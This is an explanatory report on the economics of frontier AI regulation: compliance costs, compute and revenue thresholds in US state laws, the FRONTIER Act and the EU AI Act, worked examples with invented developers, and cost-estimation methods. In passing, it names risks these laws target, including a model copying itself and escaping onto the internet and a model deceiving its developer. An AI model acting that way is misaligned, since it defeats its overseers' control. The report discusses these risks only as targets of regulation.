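# Compliance Costs and Incumbent Advantage in Frontier AI Regulation

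## The dispute and the four kinds of oversight

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposals that cover the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that build them. Its main aim is to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that escapes human control. Complying with the rules takes money and time, and since 2023 politicians, investors and developers have argued over who benefits from that burden. Critics say it protects the largest firms from competition. Defenders reply that the rules apply only to firms that can easily pay. The two camps often have different laws in mind, and a law that requires developers to publish a document burdens them much less than one that makes them wait for permission.

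Many of these laws use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which models they cover. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. FLOP is a total, but the similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, and policy papers sometimes confuse the two.

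US laws and bills repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They define a *frontier developer* as one that has trained, or begun training, a model above that threshold. Compute is convenient for legislators because a developer knows the figure roughly before training starts, but it is a crude guide to danger. When Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, endorsed a California bill with a 10^26 threshold, it called the number an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, similarly recommends compute as a first filter, together with exemptions, tiered duties and tests of what a model can do.

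### What a developer has to do

Witnesses raised all four kinds of oversight at one US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted companies to disclose the data they train on and how their models perform. This is a *transparency duty*, a legal duty to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval, so it can keep working while it prepares the disclosures.

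Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked among other things for "specific tests that a model has to pass" before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. This is a *prescriptive rule*, which states in advance which measures a developer must take. A well-known provision of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

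Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed oversight modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. A company would have to make a "safety case" for its product, and scientifically qualified outsiders would judge whether it had dealt with the risks. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has no checklist to follow, so it must identify the hazards of its own system, choose the evidence and persuade reviewers who may not be satisfied.

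Altman first asked for a federal agency that would license the development of any model above a set level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke the safety standards. Under *licensing*, a developer must apply and wait for an authority's permission before training or releasing a model. The wait adds to the cost of compliance, and it can cost more than the paperwork if a competitor releases first. Altman was less definite in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he asked for "licensing or registration requirements". Registration alone is a much lighter burden, since the developer only has to tell the government that the model exists.

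Real laws and proposals mix the four. Marcus wanted a safety case as the condition for a licence, and Altman wanted a licence, fixed tests and independent audits. Laws that people describe as pure transparency measures also mix them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from a Washington think tank, compares nine state bills, codes and voluntary schemes. All nine call on developers to publish a safety framework, but also to assess and reduce the risks of their models, which is more work than publishing. Illinois adds a compulsory outside evaluation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, goes further by combining published test results and independent review with a government power to block dangerous models.

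The debate has shifted since 2023, when the industry's best-known executive asked for licensing and the idea was respectable. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS finds that the heavier state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice passed. An argument about barriers to entry first made against licensing may therefore apply poorly to the laws now in force.

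### How the dispute began

Twelve days before the hearing, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google document under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's usage, is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI lacked one, and that free models would overtake both.

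Sernau's evidence came from *open-weight models*, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta launched LLaMA in February 2023, and its weights leaked about a week later. Hobbyists and university groups began adapting it almost at once, using low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a far smaller set of numbers to adjust the model's behavior. An update of this kind cost about $100. Vicuna, a chatbot that a group of universities built on LLaMA, cost $300 to train. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

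Those prices exclude what Meta had spent on training LLaMA, so they show only how cheaply people could adapt a capable model once they had one. Patel and Ahmad themselves disagreed with the memo. Sernau advised Google to publish the weights of some small models and work with the open-source community, and did not look to government for help.

Then Altman asked for licences. After the memo, a suspicious reader could see this as an attempt to use the law to keep out competitors that technology would not. Rowe (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony*, reported on the day of the hearing that critics saw the proposal as a way to limit innovation. *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats*, a blog post, explicitly linked the proposal to the memo. It declined to question Altman's motives and argued that they did not matter much, since a licence would raise a barrier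 against domestic competitors regardless. Such a barrier is usually called a *regulatory moat*, meaning protection from competitors that a firm gains because a rule costs them more than it costs the firm.

The memo is weak evidence about Altman, since it records the worries of one engineer at a different company. The hearing gives better evidence, but it is mixed. Altman asked for a licensing agency, but he also told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry instead of the public. He said this would "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley doubted that any agency could avoid capture and proposed letting injured people sue the developers instead.

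Two years later Altman had changed his position. In May 2025 he told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. Neither motive for wanting licences easily explains the change. If his firm wanted them to keep out competitors, it gave up that advantage, and if it wanted them for safety, it dropped the idea while its models were becoming more capable.

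In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in a post of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A year later, after a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked to the press, people who want stricter rules made the same charge. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government should be able to take such a model down before arguing about it, and that Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first. So a charge of self-interest can mean that a rule is too heavy for small firms, which would protect incumbents from competition, or that it is too light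 for the firm proposing it, which would not.

### The two positions

The case against these laws starts from the idea that compliance is largely a *fixed cost*, about the same whatever the size of the developer or the model. A developer has to write a safety framework, keep it current, run evaluations and respond to the regulator. A company with billions in revenue can add a department to do this, while a startup has to use its founders' time and money it would otherwise have spent on hiring engineers. If the law also requires approval, an incumbent can keep selling its older model while it waits, but a startup has nothing else to sell. Sacks made this complaint in August 2026, predicting "long queues" of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*).

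Critics do not think that exemptions for small developers solve this problem, because a threshold can cover more firms over time. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of training a model that reaches a fixed FLOP threshold falls each year. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* covers remarks of 30 November 2026 in which Sacks pointed out that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the leading models. In an October post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he had written that some ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Another concern is who sets the threshold. An essay on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, observes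 that legislators who lack expertise seek advice from the firms they mean to regulate, and end up with guardrails that "double as moats".

Critics of an approval regime differ on what they would put in its place. Sacks prefers product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), and Hawley's lawsuits are a similar approach. Other opponents of regulation have treated liability as the danger. According to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator fought SB 1047 on the ground that its liability provisions would stifle "Little Tech". When a lighter transparency bill replaced it, the complaints shifted to needless paperwork and trade secrets, which are real but smaller costs.

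Defenders' first argument is about which companies the rules cover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2026 that his company tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, mostly by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. The framework that Anthropic published in June would apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Sacks's point about cheaper computing is a good objection to a compute threshold alone, but a much weaker one to a rule with a second test like this, because cheaper chips would not raise a startup's revenue to $500 million.

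The defenders' other argument is that compliance costs are tiny beside the cost of training a frontier model, so a firm that can afford to train one can afford to comply. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that few companies would be able to train true frontier models, simply because of the resources required. On this view, the cost of training already keeps most firms out, and regulation adds little to that barrier. Serious developers also do much of the required work anyway. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, though no law required this, so a legal duty to test would have added only whatever work the law demanded beyond that.

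Kahn, who sides with Amodei, concedes that there are probably economies of scale in compliance. But he notes that restaurant chains also cope with health codes more easily than family businesses do, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less useful for an industry with only a handful of firms at the top, where losing one entrant would matter much more than losing one restaurant.

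### Four invented developers

The two sides have little to dispute about a very large company, which can afford to comply, or about a firm that no rule covers. The hard cases are a firm with an enormous budget and almost no sales, and a project that sells nothing. The four developers below and their figures are hypothetical.

| Developer | Description | Training compute of its models | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
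| A | Incumbent, already selling frontier models | Above 10^26 FLOP | Billions of dollars in revenue |
| B | Entrant with one frontier model | Above 10^26 FLOP | $1.5 billion spent over three years; $20 million in revenue |
| C | Small company | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $30 million in revenue |
| D | Non-profit that releases its model's weights | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No revenue |

Suppose a rule imposed a one-time cost of $5 million on each company, a figure chosen only for illustration. If A earns $5 billion, it would pay 0.1% of its revenue, while C would pay about 17%. This difference is the critics' argument in its simplest form. However, C's model used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both compute thresholds mentioned so far, so neither would cover it.

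The two positions conflict over B. The $5 million is a quarter of its revenue and a third of one percent of what it has spent. A critic will quote the first figure and a defender the second, and both are correct. The second is a better measure of whether B could afford to enter the market, because B has relied on investors' money rather than sales. The first matters more if those investors stop funding B, since it would then have to pay any recurring cost out of its $20 million in revenue.

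D's compliance costs cannot be expressed as a percentage of revenue. It trained its model with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so whether it has any duties can depend on which compute threshold a rule uses. Money may not be its main difficulty. Once D releases the weights, other people have copies that it cannot monitor, correct or recall. If a rule required developers to keep control of their models, D could comply only by no longer publishing weights.

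## Which developers each regime covers

A law's scope clause, usually found among the definitions at the front, defines which developers and models the law covers, and therefore whether B or D has any duties under it. To tell whether a company is covered, a reader needs to know the training compute of its largest model, its revenue and its spending. The reader also needs to know what period each figure covers and whether the law joins its tests with "and" or "or".

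### How to read a scope clause

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the model for most of the American texts. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* sets out its definitions. The basic tier covers frontier developers, defined by the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also has gross revenue of more than $500 million a year. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework.

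Several details in those definitions can change how a company is classified. The compute figure includes both the original training run and later modifications, so a developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has crossed the threshold. The revenue figure includes all sales across the corporate group, so a modest AI lab inside a large retailer would be a large developer if it trained a frontier model. A company can also become a frontier developer months before it has a product, because starting a training run is enough.

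New York's law has two limits that California's lacks. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities doing academic research.

### The American tiers

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a company as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. B, which had spent $1.5 billion, would almost certainly have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test identical to California's, and enforcement will start in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with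 California*. The amendment moved B from New York's heavy tier to its light one, although B's model and its risks had not changed.

Gluck writes that neither state's law is meant for small developers, but also that the reporting duties apply to smaller firms that meet the compute test. Both statements are correct if "small" refers to compute in the first and revenue in the second. B meets the compute test but has low revenue, so it has only the reporting duties.

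Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft with the California, New York and Illinois laws, and finds that the draft's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer largely match theirs. Illinois therefore classifies A to D the same way California does, though a large developer has more obligations there.

Congress has tried a finer division. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has three tiers:

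| Tier | Compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | No test | No test |
| Large | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. It must include its affiliates' figures and recalculate on the first day of each month. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it. Large developers must also publish a framework and pay for an annual audit, and very large ones must retain a licensed outside verifier.

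The revenue tests are lower than they look because they cover 36 months. Fifty million dollars over three years is less than $17 million a year, while a company with steady sales just above California's threshold would take in $1.5 billion over the same period. If C's sales had been steady at their current $30 million a year, it would easily meet the large tier's revenue test, and only its compute and spending would keep it out of that tier.

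The spending test addresses a complaint about a June 2026 draft. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that draft defined large developers only by revenue, with a threshold of more than $500 million. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the July bill, called this the "Ilya loophole" because a well-funded lab with no revenue could train frontier models without having any duties under the draft. The name apparently refers to Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. The post says the July bill closes the loophole because the lowest tier has no revenue test and its duties start the day a developer crosses the compute threshold.

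That is true only of the lowest tier. A lab that spent $8 billion but earned nothing would fail the revenue test for the large tier, so it would need neither a framework nor an audit. If "or" joined the two tests, as it does in Anthropic's June proposal, spending alone would be enough to put the lab in that tier.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and no vote since. Trahan later introduced a revised version without Obernolte. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, but mention no change to the tiers. The table's figures come from the July text, so anyone judging the revised bill should check them against its definitions.

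### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Among model developers, those whose models pose systemic risk have the heaviest duties under the Act, including assessing risks and protecting the models against theft.

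The EU also has a lower tier, which imposes some documentation and copyright duties on the developer of any general-purpose model on its market. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and C's model used 50 times as much. C therefore has these duties if it sells in Europe, although no American regime described here covers it.

The table below assumes that all four developers offer their models in Europe and in the three US states, and that A has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

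| Regime | A (incumbent) | B (entrant) | C (small company) | D (non-profit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York RAISE, before amendment | Large | Large | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York RAISE, after amendment | Large | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
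| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Very large | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Systemic risk | Basic duties | Systemic risk |

D's entry for Europe needs a qualification. The Act covers models that a developer supplies "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, but a non-profit could argue that its release is not commercial.

B's duties vary the most between regimes. The American laws assign the heavier duties by revenue, and B has hardly any. The EU uses only compute, and B has used more than ten times the threshold. B therefore falls in the same tier as A in the EU but a much lower one in America. If the EU's duties cost B and A about the same, B is in the position that critics of regulation describe. The American laws largely spare B this, but they also leave a company that has spent $1.5 billion on frontier AI with no duty to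 publish a safety framework.

B may not stay in the lowest tier for long. Suppose it began selling a year ago and has earned $20 million so far. If its sales stayed flat, its revenue over the past 36 months would pass $50 million eighteen months from now. The FRONTIER Act would then class it as large if it had still spent at least $1 billion over the preceding three years. California and New York would not do so until its sales had grown 25-fold.

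### How many firms and models

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act present it as a law for very few companies. Representative Scott Franklin puts the number at a "handful" and says the Act does not cover startups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would count as very large. These figures fit the count of five to ten American firms at the frontier that Ball and Ramakrishnan gave in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025).

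Franklin's description fits the two upper tiers but not the lowest, where a startup that trains a big enough model has duties whatever it earns. The number of companies like B is harder to establish, partly because the leading developers have stopped publishing how much compute they use. New York must publish a list of the large developers that file with it, but B would not have to file.

The European threshold covers many more models. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the total will have risen since. The number of firms is smaller, because one company may release several models a year.

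### Covering firms by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators should stop using compute to decide which companies to cover, and use spending on AI research and development (R&D) instead. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI R&D in the last calendar year or plans to in the current one.

One argument against compute thresholds is that training compute is a poor measure of a model's ability. Supporters of California's SB 1047 expected the next generation of models to be much larger than GPT-4. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning at length before giving them. Compute used while answering does not count as training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, and would almost certainly have fallen below SB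 1047's threshold.

Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Developers once used about 99% of it on the initial run, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20%, and it is less clear what to count in those stages. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the compute one model uses to write training data for another, and whether to count the repeated part of a run twice if the run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Two states could decide differently and so disagree about whether they cover the same model. Developers would have an incentive to choose the accounting that kept them below the threshold, so regulators would have to audit training runs, which would add costs for everyone without improving safety.

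Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can endanger the rest. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, but drugs take years to develop and do not change after they ship.

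A spending test also has practical advantages. Legislators without technical training can understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A high enough threshold exempts small firms, which reduces the pressure toward concentration that worries critics of regulation.

The obvious way to evade such a test is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of looking through corporate structures, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to spot. Their argument depends on the law being well drafted. The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves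 out a subsidiary that a company owns directly. The omission is probably a mistake, but a company near the threshold could try to exploit it.

The more serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, is that a spending test may miss dangerous models from developers that spend less. They write that if models well behind the frontier became able to help someone build a biological weapon, covering the largest firms would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and that they have no very good answer for the other developers. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and doubt that strict limits on possessing models would work.

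Their sample clause could also miss developers nearer the frontier. B has spent an average of $500 million a year, so the clause would exclude it entirely unless most of its spending fell in one year, though every American law in the table above covers B at least lightly. A lower spending threshold or a longer window would close this gap.

The American laws are hybrids, with a compute test for entry and a money test for the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard a hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. Requiring a company to meet both tests keeps more small firms out, but it also means that a dangerous developer escapes the heavier duties if it falls below either threshold. Oddly, the FRONTIER Act counts security and evaluation as AI development spending, so a company just under $1 billion moves closer to the large tier with every extra dollar it spends on safety testing.

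### Whether the thresholds confine the burden

As defenders claim, the size thresholds in today's American laws broadly keep the burden on rich firms. That may become less true as developers grow and computing gets cheaper. If C doubled its training compute every year, its model would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk in the second year and the American 10^26 threshold in the fifth. C would then have the heaviest duties in Europe but the lightest in America, unless it had also begun to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

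Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models industry-wide would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected each year to add more models than the year before. This supports David Sacks's warning, in the post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, insofar as it concerns a fixed compute threshold with no other criteria. The EU has such a threshold, while the American laws have one only for their lowest tier, where the duties are light.

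Thresholds can also leave out developers who ought to be covered. D's model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a very large amount when GPT-4 came out, and none of the American laws applies to it. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can give the small model much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The original RAISE Act covered distilled versions of frontier models if the compute used to train them cost more than $5 million, but the amended definition has no such provision. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

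A single threshold can't easily satisfy both complaints. One low enough to cover D will soon cover C as well, and one high enough to exempt C for a decade will miss many capable models. The Commission can partly avoid this problem by designating particular models, but then a small developer can't know in advance whether its models will be designated.

#### Firms that stay small

A threshold might also discourage firms from growing. AI laws are too new, and frontier developers too few, for anyone to have measured this effect, but economists have studied it closely in France, where many labour rules apply once a firm has 50 employees. Firms of that size must set up a works council, share profits with their staff and follow stricter procedures for collective dismissals.

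Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used administrative records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. In most economies the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulges just below 50 employees and drops suddenly at 50. They built a model in which more talented managers run larger firms, and used it to estimate how costly the rules that apply from 50 employees would have to be to produce that pattern. They estimated a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, and a loss to the whole economy of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely in response.

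In that study, small firms gained because they avoided the rules and paid lower wages, which fell as regulated firms hired fewer people. Large firms lost, but workers lost the most. The size exemption therefore favoured the firms below the threshold, although critics of AI regulation sometimes cite threshold effects as evidence that regulation favours incumbents.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used patents to measure how the same threshold affected invention. The share of firms that patented dipped just below 50 employees. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, they looked at firms whose export markets had grown for reasons outside their control. Such firms usually respond by inventing more, but those just under the threshold responded much less, presumably because growth would have brought them under the rules. They estimated that the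 regulation lowered innovation across the economy by more than 5%. Almost all the loss was in minor improvements, and radical inventions seemed unaffected.

How far this carries over depends on what the threshold measures. A French manager can stay at 49 employees by leaving one post unfilled, and a developer could similarly stop training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and lose little in quality, so some bunching below compute thresholds seems likely if the duties above them are expensive. C has the strongest incentive to do this, because its next model would be right at the European threshold and a slightly smaller one would avoid the systemic-risk duties. B cannot do the same, because it would have to cut its compute more than tenfold and would no longer have a frontier model to sell.

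A revenue threshold should distort behaviour much less. If crossing a $500 million threshold added $5 million a year in compliance costs, a company with a 20% profit margin would gain by staying under it only if it gave up less than $25 million in revenue. A company growing faster than 5% a year would pass through that range within a year. The French finding about minor improvements also suggests that a developer with a major advance would release it even if the added revenue took it over the threshold. These are inferences from labour law, and the evidence will be better once New York and California have a few years of filings.

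### Phase-in periods and adjustable thresholds

Legislators can make a threshold less abrupt by giving firms time to comply after they cross it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that becomes large has 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor, or until a year after the act becomes law if that is later. B's accountants could see the change coming well in advance, because a 36-month total moves slowly. Even so, 90 days is a short time to find an auditor with experience of frontier safety, since the market for them is small. The lowest tier has no grace period, though developers plan runs of 10^26 FLOP long in advance.

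France now gives firms much longer. Since 2020, many of the duties tied to a headcount threshold have applied only after a firm has stayed above it for five years in a row. A five-year delay would remove most of the incentive to stop at 49 employees, but a frontier AI company can become a leading developer less than five years after its founding. One year might suit B better than 90 days or five years, provided that incident reports start immediately.

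The other remedy is to move the threshold. In California a state department can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to enact them. New York gives its regulator broad powers to write rules. Morrison Foerster notes that these include adding reporting requirements, so the regulator could increase the burden as well as reduce it. The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament.

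Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible Commerce Department official can raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision, and give 180 days' notice of an increase. The power to raise them meets Sacks's objection fairly well, since cheaper computing is one of the factors the official must consider. Congress would have to pass another law to cover small but dangerous models. Two years is also a long interval in this industry, since on the schedule assumed above, C's training compute would quadruple between reviews.

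A threshold could instead rise automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date, and their central forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep the number of covered developers small without officials having to update the threshold, and would leave less to lobby over. However, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. A relative threshold makes sense for risks that appear first at the frontier, such as a model's new ability to deceive its developer, but much less sense for risks that remain in models no longer at the frontier.

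## How to estimate what compliance costs

Thresholds determine who has duties under a law. Estimates of what those duties cost vary widely, sometimes even for the same firm. Much of the disagreement comes from which work the estimators attributed to the law and what they divided its cost by, both of which a reader can check.

### From a list of duties to a cost

Governments have standard methods for estimating what rules cost. Australia's *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2024) has officials add up administrative costs such as record-keeping, substantive costs such as equipment and professional advice, and the cost of delay. An AI developer can adapt this method fairly easily.

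The developer first lists its duties and breaks each into tasks. A duty to publish a safety framework might mean writing it, paying lawyers to check it, training staff to follow it and revising it every year. The wording of the law affects the cost. Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028, but the auditor only has to check that the developer followed its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. Such a check should cost much less than an independent judgment of whether the model is dangerous.

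The developer then subtracts the cost of the work it already does. The remainder is the *incremental cost*, the amount the rule adds to what the developer would have spent on safety without it. The Office of Impact Analysis gives the example of a rule requiring perimeter fences at airports, which adds no burden if airports put up fences anyway. A fixed cost is not always incremental, since a duty to write a framework adds nothing for a developer that already has one.

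Suppose a law required B, the invented entrant, to do the work in this table. The figures are also invented.

| Task | Full cost | Already spending | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and maintain a safety framework | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Test the model before release | $3,000,000 | $2,400,000 | $600,000 |
| Hire an outside auditor | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Report incidents and take legal advice | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
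| Total | $4,200,000 | $2,600,000 | $1,600,000 |

Attributing all of B's safety work to the law would overstate the law's cost by a factor of 2.6. But subtracting the work a firm would do anyway can also reveal a disadvantage for entrants. If A already does everything in the table except the audit, the law costs it $500,000, less than a third of what it costs B, although A is much larger. Australian officials subtract what a "normally efficient business" would spend, and a single baseline like that would hide the difference between A and B. It would also leave out an effect of the legal duty, which is that a firm can no longer drop the work when money is short.

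The developer prices staff time by multiplying the hours a task takes by the hourly cost of the people who do it and the number of times a year they do it. The hourly cost should include overheads such as payroll taxes and office space. Australia's default is to multiply the wage by 1.75. Outside fees are simpler to estimate because the developer can ask for quotes. One-time costs have to be spread over a period of years. A rule that costs $1 million to set up and $500,000 a year to follow averages $600,000 a year over ten years, the Australian default, but $833,000 a year over three, which is closer to how far ahead an AI startup plans.

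The total should include delay only if waiting for the government keeps a product off the market. If approval takes six months but the product needed another four months of work anyway, the Office of Impact Analysis counts two months of lost sales.

Legal risk is harder to price. A rough method is to multiply each possible penalty by its probability. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation and New York at $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a 5% chance of one maximum fine in California has an expected cost of $50,000. The Australian method leaves out fines, which is reasonable for a government estimating the cost of obeying the law. It also leaves out licence fees and any opportunity costs not caused by delay. A developer's own budget should include all of these. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026),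 in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, warn that opportunity costs may exceed compliance costs over time, because the money or staff would otherwise have helped the firm grow. For B, the largest real cost of the work in the table above might be the months that two of its best researchers spend on it.

### Why the share falls as the model gets more expensive

Dividing the total by the cost of the model gives the *cost share*. If K is what the model cost to build, F is the fixed compliance cost, and v is the extra compliance cost for each dollar of K, then

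cost share = (F + vK) / K = F/K + v.

F covers items such as a framework or an incident-reporting procedure. vK covers work that grows with the model, such as longer testing or stronger security for more valuable weights. As K rises, F/K shrinks and the share falls toward v. With F at $1 million and v at 0.1%, the share is 20.1% for a $5 million model, 1.1% for a $100 million model, and less than 0.2% for B's $1.5 billion model.

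In this formula, the size of the whole share determines whether a rule is affordable, but only F determines whether it favours large developers. A cheap rule can therefore still favour incumbents, while a cost exactly proportional to K, however high, is neutral because it takes the same share from everyone.

### The Future Society's estimate

The most detailed public attempt to estimate these numbers for model developers is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published in December 2023 by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, and the analysis estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under consideration. Negotiators did not adopt the article in that form, so the estimate is for a rule that never took effect.

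The analysts tried to count only incremental costs. They assumed that internal evaluation of each model would take five extra staff three months. At San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to about €425,000 a year, that would cost €362,500. They assumed this work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute. An outside evaluation would cost about €92,000, and some models would fail and need another. They expected an average of 1.1 outside evaluations for a 10^24 FLOP model, each lasting one month, and 1.9 for a 10^26 FLOP model, each lasting three months. Documentation and a quality management system, meaning the internal procedures that keep a firm in compliance, would cost €360,000 for a model of any size.

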